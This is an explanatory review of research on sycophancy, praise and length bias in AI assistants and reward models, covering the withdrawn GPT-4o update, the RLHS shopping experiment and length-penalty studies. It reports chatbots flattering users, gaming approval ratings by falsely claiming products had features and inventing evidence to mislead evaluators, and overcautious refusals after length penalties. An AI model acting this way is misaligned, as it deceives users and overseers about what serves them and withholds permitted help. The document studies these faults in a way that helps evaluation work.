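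Most of the evidence on whether praise improves later work comes from research on human teachers and other advisers. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 results on feedback of all kinds. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but it made performance worse in more than a third of cases. They argued that feedback works less well when it shifts attention from the task to the self. In a 2007 review, John Hattie and Helen Timperley reported that, in the same analysis, feedback with praise improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations and feedback without praise improved it by 0.34. Discouraging feedback lowered performance, so making feedback harsh does not correct the problem of excessive praise.

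Praise can affect people's motivation more than their performance. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that positive feedback increased people's interest in a task. It also made college students, but not children, more likely to continue it in their free time. A user learning to draw for pleasure may therefore benefit from encouragement even if the next drawing is no better.

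What the praise is for may matter too. In experiments published in 1998, Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck praised children for doing well on a set of problems, then gave them a harder set on which they did badly. On a final set, children praised for intelligence did worse than at the start, while those praised for effort did better. But when Yue Li and Timothy Bates tested the idea with Chinese children in studies published in 2019, they found little or no effect on performance, which weakens the case for the popular advice to praise effort.

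Exaggerated praise carries a separate risk. It may discourage the people who seem to need praise most from trying something difficult. In a 2014 study by Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, 240 children copied a painting and then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter. Some notes called the drawing beautiful and others called it incredibly beautiful. After the inflated praise, children with high self-esteem chose harder pictures to copy next, while those with low self-esteem chose easier ones, perhaps because they feared falling short of the new standard.

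Encouragement can also make criticism easier to use. In 2014, David Yeager and colleagues reported that more seventh-grade students revised an essay when the teacher's critical comments came with a note explaining that the teacher had high standards and believed the student could meet them. The effect was strongest among Black students, who might otherwise have suspected bias, but the samples were small.

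These findings need testing before anyone applies them to AI assistants, because a teacher's confidence in a student rests on months of acquaintance and many of the participants were children. They do suggest what useful praise might look like. Suppose a woman shares a draft complaint to her landlord. If the assistant replies, "This is a powerful, beautifully written letter," she has nothing to use. If it replies, "The dates in your second paragraph make the delay hard to dispute, so I'd move them to the top," she learns what works and how to build on it, and the praise would not fit a letter without dates.

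### The GPT-4o update

The withdrawn ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows that undeserved agreement and praise can pass a developer's tests. OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

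According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Bo and colleagues quote the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Results from the standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

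The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's oversight than about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Before the release, users approved of the model, but people who had examined it closely had doubts. OpenAI acted on the users' approval and released it. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

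### Disagreeing too much

A developer who punishes agreement may produce an assistant that objects in order to seem independent. Suppose a contrarian assistant agrees with only 50% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones. If it agrees with the user who was 60% sure, her confidence should rise to 88%, about the same as with the selective assistant. If it disagrees, her confidence should fall only to 45%, because it disputes so many correct claims. With the selective assistant, it should fall to 16%. Out of 100 claims like hers, the contrarian assistant would wrongly dispute 30 and the selective one 6. A user who took the contrarian assistant's objections as seriously as the selective one's would abandon many good ideas.

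Some measures of sycophancy could encourage this error. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025) on mathematical and medical questions, in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. In the other sycophantic cases, they corrected a wrong answer after the user objected. A developer who prevented all these changes would lose about three corrections for each error avoided. The ratio depends on how often the objections in the test were right, but it shows why a count of changed answers is a poor target. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also cites research arguing that suppressing sycophancy can impair a model's ability to update its answers rationally.

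Interventions inside a model can also reduce deserved agreement. When Vennemeyer and colleagues suppressed the direction for genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B, the model agreed less often with users who were right, by an average of 8.7 percentage points across layers, while its sycophantic agreement hardly changed. A careless intervention could therefore remove useful agreement and leave the sycophancy in place. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues likewise warn against shifting a model towards assuming that users are wrong.

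The disapproving AI in the live chats about personal conflicts was designed to be contrarian. It made people more willing to apologise than the affirming AI did, but it would have condemned a blameless person just as readily. If a woman had objected to her brother borrowing her car without asking, an AI like this might have persuaded her to apologise to him.

Even a correct objection doesn't always help. One student in the debugging experiment insisted that his program was not overfitting, meaning that it had not learned accidental details of its training data. The corrective chatbot explained that it was, but he ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

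An assistant can avoid both errors by checking the claim before taking a side and raising an objection only if it could change what the user does. It should tell the man with the credit card that he is right, but also that it may be worth keeping some cash for emergencies, because without it he could end up charging the next car repair to the card at 22%.

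## How to test whether a favoured feature helps

People sometimes give high ratings to answers that serve them badly, so high ratings for long or agreeable answers don't establish that those features help. Five tests give better evidence. A researcher can remove the feature and keep the content, check whether the assistant uses the feature more when users need it more, measure an outcome instead of a rating, ask users to rate the answer again once they know the consequences, or have trained people judge what lay readers miss.

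### Removing the feature and keeping the content

Suppose an assistant ends every answer about tax with a summary. A researcher deletes the summary from half of the answers and asks all the readers to fill in the same tax form. If both groups make the same number of mistakes, the summary didn't help them on this task. The test works best for features that are easy to separate from the content, such as repetition, exclamation marks and praise.

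So far, researchers have mostly used this test on reward models, as with the controlled rewrite pairs. When Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to mathematics problems, they required only that a reward model prefer the correct answer to a wrong one equally often in its short and long versions, not that it ignore length altogether. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of answers that separate content quality from wordiness, and use them to correct the reward model. Such pairs show what raises a score, but to learn whether the feature helps anyone, a researcher has to give both versions to people and see what they understand or do.

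The test is harder to interpret when removing the feature also removes information. Deleting a definition makes an answer both shorter and less informative. If novices then do worse, the cause is probably the missing definition rather than the shorter length. Deleting "I'm not sure" likewise removes information about how reliable the answer is.

A study can also miss a benefit that few people receive. If a warning about deleted files saves one user in a hundred from losing a day's work, a study of 200 people will include about two who would benefit from it. The researcher may find no difference between the groups and wrongly conclude that the warning is padding.

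### Checking whether the feature follows the user's need

An assistant that uses a feature well should use it more where it helps more. Researchers already test hedging this way when they check whether an assistant expresses more doubt when it is wrong, and agreement when they compare its responses to right and wrong claims. To test length, a researcher could send the same question from a self-described beginner and a self-described specialist. If both receive the same six paragraphs, at least one probably gets the wrong amount of explanation. The test is easy to run because it needs only the assistant's answers.

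Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, ran a version of this test on reward models. They took pairs of answers from forums about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, where people's ratings depend on length to different degrees. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. An ordinary reward model relied heavily on length in all four forums, but one with a standard correction relied on it much less. The researchers' own method, which adjusts for length separately for each request, matched the differences between the forums more closely.

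That comparison shows whether a reward model matches people's preferences, which may be mistaken. An assistant can also adjust a feature to users' needs without meeting those needs. For example, it might give more reassurance to more anxious users, as the test requires, but make them more anxious over time. Other features, such as plain wording, help nearly everyone, so an assistant can be right to use them all the time.

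### Measuring an outcome instead of a rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how far ratings and outcomes can diverge. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and have three models to choose from. The chatbot could see each model's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers scored the shopper's decision as follows:

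- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying an item without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid

A shopper who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would therefore score 0.8. The researchers first trained a chatbot on ratings that the simulated shoppers gave right after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose while the outcome score fell below zero, which means the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Chatbots for restaurant recommendations and online course advising also produced higher satisfaction and worse outcomes as training went on.

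An outcome measure covers only what the researcher chose to count. This one is based on a single requirement and the price, so a shopper who paid more for a better picture and was happy with it would score worse. Similarly, a comprehension quiz would miss the value of an answer that calmed someone down. Researchers may also have to measure something that comes before the outcome. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, for example, measured people's willingness to apologise rather than whether they later did.

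### Asking again once the consequences are known

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Let U be how well things eventually go for the user. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating it:

- immediate rating: the average of U, given what the user believes after the answer
- hindsight rating: the average of U, given what a separate model of the world predicts

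An assistant can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic. In hindsight training, the simulated shopper makes a decision and a language model simulates the result before the evaluator rates the conversation. The simulation doesn't take the assistant's claims as evidence, so claiming that a television has 8K resolution doesn't make it true in the simulated result. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant can't cause them by exaggerating.

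The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with 100 assigned to each. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
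| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the outcome score.

Hindsight training on shopping also carried over to other tasks. On a general test of whether models invent facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. The sycophancy rate changed little, from 68.5% before training to 70.0% with immediate ratings and 66.7% with hindsight ratings.

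The experiment with people is good evidence that a second rating can reveal harm that the first one misses. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because a language model supplied all the ratings used to train both chatbots. Human raters might have been harder or easier to mislead. The participants also made imaginary purchases based on prepared replies and learned the result almost at once. Those who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't find out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product.

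Shopping suits this test because the missing fact is easy to reveal. If an assistant advises a woman to confront her sister, nobody can show her what would have happened if she had waited. Hindsight can also make people judge good advice unfairly. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people judged the same decision more harshly when it had turned out badly, even though they knew what the decision-maker had known. An assistant that correctly tells patients that an operation has an 80% chance of success may get a poor rating from the one in five for whom it fails. Averaging over many patients reduces this problem, since good advice turns out well more often than bad advice.

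### Having trained people judge the answers

Some faults never become obvious to the user. In the study by Chi and colleagues, lay readers caught only 60% of the endorsing behaviour that two clinically trained annotators had agreed on. Similarly, a lawyer can spot a wrong filing deadline that a tenant has no reason to doubt.

Confident wording makes untrained people worse at judging responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human approval taught models to mislead evaluators who were short of time, for example by inventing evidence or selecting only what supported their answer.

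A judge's approval can become less reliable during training. In an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), a weak language model checked answers against a list of criteria, and an assistant trained on its verdicts. A stronger panel of models then reviewed the criteria that the weak judge had newly counted as met, and rejected 39% of them early in training and 65% later. These judges were all language models, but the result suggests that the longer an assistant trains on one judge's approval, the more it needs checking by a better judge.

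Experts don't always agree, though. The clinically trained annotators agreed much less about endorsement than about soothing, and the three psychiatrists who rated mental health answers hardly agreed at all. Experts can also value information the user doesn't need, such as a paragraph on the side effects of insulin for a woman who has injected it for twenty years. They can judge whether an answer is sound, but only the user or a later measurement can show whether it helped.

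### An invented study of length

These tests are more informative together. Suppose researchers recruit 100 novices and 100 experts for each of two versions of an explanation, one short and one long. Everyone rates the explanation and takes a comprehension test marked out of 100, and the researchers record how long the experts spend reading.

| | Short answer | Long answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
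| Novices' rating, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Experts' rating, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Novices' comprehension | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Experts' comprehension | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| Experts' reading time | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | +2 minutes |

The long answer is warranted for novices if they consider a 20-point gain worth the extra reading. Experts spend twice as long reading it and learn no more, so nothing in this study justifies their preference for it. With groups of 100, their two-point drop could easily be due to chance if scores typically vary by about 15 points from person to person, so it doesn't show that the length confused them.

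The comprehension scores show that the long answer helps novices but not experts. The ratings don't show this difference, because both groups preferred the long answer by the same half point. Since experts liked it just as much without learning anything, novices may also have liked it for its length or air of authority rather than because they learned from it.

Averaging over everyone would also hide the difference. Long answers raise comprehension by an average of 9 points and ratings by half a point, which could lead a developer to make every answer long. If n is the share of novices among users, choosing long answers for everyone changes average comprehension by

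20n − 2(1 − n) = 22n − 2

The long answer raises average comprehension whenever more than one user in eleven is a novice. With equal numbers of novices and experts, average comprehension is 70 if everyone gets the short answer and 79 if everyone gets the long one. Giving novices the long answer and experts the short one raises the average only to 80, but it also saves each expert two minutes. A developer who measured only comprehension would see little reason to adapt the answers.

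The study might miss a benefit to experts that a harder test would reveal, because experts who score 90 can improve by at most 10 points. The long answer might also help experts in a way the study doesn't measure, such as by giving them an example to use in teaching.

### Why preference benchmarks cannot settle the matter

Developers usually evaluate reward models on a preference benchmark, a fixed collection of requests and answers with labels showing which answer is better. The reward model gets a point whenever it scores the better answer higher. If the labels come from ratings like those in the invented study, they will mark the long answer as better for both novices and experts. But even a benchmark with perfect labels can fail to show whether a correction to the reward model worked, because training the assistant produces new answers that aren't in the collection.

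Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this problem by penalising length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, using this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers set the penalty level λ (lambda) to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 100-token answer loses 8. They ran the training four times at each level, with different random seeds, for a total of 12 runs. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, where a model has to write its own answer to a factual question, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For TriviaQA, the models also stated how likely each answer was to be right.

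| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at the highest penalty level, the model became significantly less accurate on TriviaQA, stated more confidence and was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

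The model's overconfidence, measured as the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, grew from 24 percentage points without a penalty to 43 at λ = 8. Most of the increase came from accuracy, which fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by 4.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They think training pressure moved from length to confidence, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher and a length penalty also favours dropping hedges. The explanation is plausible, but they did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. The penalty may also have damaged the model's open-ended answers in some other way. The four runs at λ = 8 evidently differed a lot, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29% to 52%. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

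Using only one reward model is a particular limitation, because another might push the assistant towards a different fault. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The remaining problem they found was overcautious refusals, which they illustrated with examples, but they did not measure how much the penalty contributed. A developer therefore can't assume that a length penalty will always produce overconfidence.

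The researchers also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or overcorrected and made the assistant worse. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true value of every answer.

To see why, suppose two developers use the same corrected reward model, which now favours shorter answers. The first developer's assistant states its doubts in answers of any length, while the second's tends to leave them out of short ones. The reward model gets the same benchmark score in both cases, because the stored answers haven't changed. But training for brevity makes only the second assistant overconfident. The proof similarly keeps the stored answers, their scores, their true values and the correction the same, and changes only the model that the developer starts from.

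The theorem shows that a benchmark can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. Each reward model picked from several answers, and other reward models scored the picks. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of those picks, and 0.61 when the researchers instead used each reward model for training. A better benchmark score is therefore a useful but unreliable sign of a better assistant.

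*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a version that estimates the typical score for answers of about the same length and subtracts it from each answer's score. Across five reward models, this reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to many different questions.

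An assistant, however, has to choose between answers to the same question. When Lamparth and colleagues compared 64 answers to each question, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The correction made little practical difference, as answers chosen with it won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with answers chosen without it. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the same setting for all five models, and a developer who tuned it might do better. Lamparth and Fein also led the work on a rival method, which improved the win rate for four of the five models in the same test.

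Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers that propose or test ways to reduce bias in this kind of training. None reported enough evidence to show that its method removed a bias without creating another. For five of the methods, the assistant's answers got worse in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the retest. Another 12 papers reported better answers but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not isolate the method's effect on answer quality. Some of the 30 methods may still have worked despite the missing evidence.

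The proposed remedy is to examine what the assistant writes after training. A researcher trains one assistant with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, or uses each reward model to pick the best of several answers. Two kinds of change then matter:

- ΔJ: the change in the average true value of the answers
- Δ_j: the change in the average amount of each other feature j that is supposed to be spurious

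If the answers improve and the other spurious features stay the same, the correction worked. If the answers improve but also become, for example, more sycophantic, the improvement hides a new bias. If they don't improve and another spurious feature changes, the bias has moved to that feature. If they get worse and nothing else changes, the correction went too far. A second theorem shows that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four cases.

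Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models. They also advise reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because the spread also affects training. When answers get worse, researchers should try weaker versions of the correction to see whether the original was too strong. If no weaker version helps, the correction has probably removed something useful.

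Even then, a researcher can only claim that no bias moved to the features on the list. The remedy also depends on measuring the true value of an answer, which is the hardest part. In the experiment with the length penalty, a loss showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, and neither test measures whether an answer helped anyone. Researchers can estimate an answer's value with comprehension tests, hindsight ratings or trained judges.

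### Adjusting for length by request

The oldest corrections treat length the same way for every request. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) divides the reward model into a main part, which should learn what people value, and a second part, which should absorb the preference for length. The ODIN method gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output when training the assistant. Developers can also balance the training data so that raters prefer the longer answer no more often than the shorter one.

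Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) object in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that many corrections assume a linear relation between length and score. They found that scores rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore lower the scores of very long answers for words that had not raised them. Their method trains a small separate model to learn the curve, then trains the reward model to stop following it. But it still applies the same curve to every request, whether for a phone number or an explanation of inflation.

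The method of Bu and colleagues keeps separate scores for quality and length, and adds a weight that depends on the request:

score = quality score + w(request) × length score

The reward model learns w from raters' choices. It can give length more weight when a user asks for a detailed explanation and less when the user needs only a fact. The researchers compared this approach with balanced data and ODIN, using WebGPT's questions and a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

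| | No correction | Balanced data | ODIN | Adjusted by request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Errors when raters chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors when raters chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite this as evidence that suppressing length can remove useful content. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by which answer the raters chose, without checking whether the request needed a long answer, so the group could include pairs where raters simply preferred padding.

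Zhao and colleagues give a reason to expect even a good correction to cause more errors on pairs where raters preferred the longer answer. A reward model could get all of these pairs right just by always picking the longer answer, so accuracy on them has to fall when a correction removes this shortcut. Overall accuracy may also fall, because raters choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

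Giving the two groups equal weight removes that advantage. Accuracy, calculated from the table, is then 58.2% with no correction, 59.2% with balanced data, 57.9% with ODIN and 61.5% with the adjustment by request. Most of the apparent damage from the uniform corrections disappears, so the doubled errors are weak evidence that these corrections harm users, though the results still favour adjusting by request.

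In other tests, adjusting by request had a less consistent advantage over making no correction. It raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.1% on a set of general conversations, but lowered it from 60.7% to 59.1% on technical questions. It also lowered accuracy slightly with two other base models, of 8 and 13 billion parameters. In all of these tests, it was more accurate than balanced data or ODIN.

Bu and colleagues also trained an assistant with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the assistant trained without a correction. Balanced data cut the average answer from 261 tokens to 125, and the resulting assistant won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. With ODIN, answers averaged 206 tokens, and the assistant won 28% and lost 31%. Adjusting by request gave an average of 228 tokens, with 37% wins and 28% losses. The assistant adjusted by request did best in these comparisons,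 and it wrote less than the uncorrected assistant but more than the two with uniform corrections.

GPT-4o's preferences are another form of approval. The researchers also did not report how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The models were small, and a model with 3 or 7 billion parameters may cut useful content when it has to be brief, while a larger one might be better at finding words it can spare. A commercial assistant may also learn from several reward signals at once, some of which could counteract the side effects of a length penalty. These experiments show that such side effects can occur, but not how large they are in current assistants.

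Adjusting by request also has the same weakness as the ratings it learns from. In the invented study, novices and experts both preferred the long answer by half a point, so a reward model trained on their ratings would not learn to treat them differently. The weight it gives to length also depends only on the request, and a novice and an expert can type the same question. To give the long answer only to novices, the developer would need comprehension scores or similar evidence about outcomes, and the assistant would need some way to tell novices from experts.
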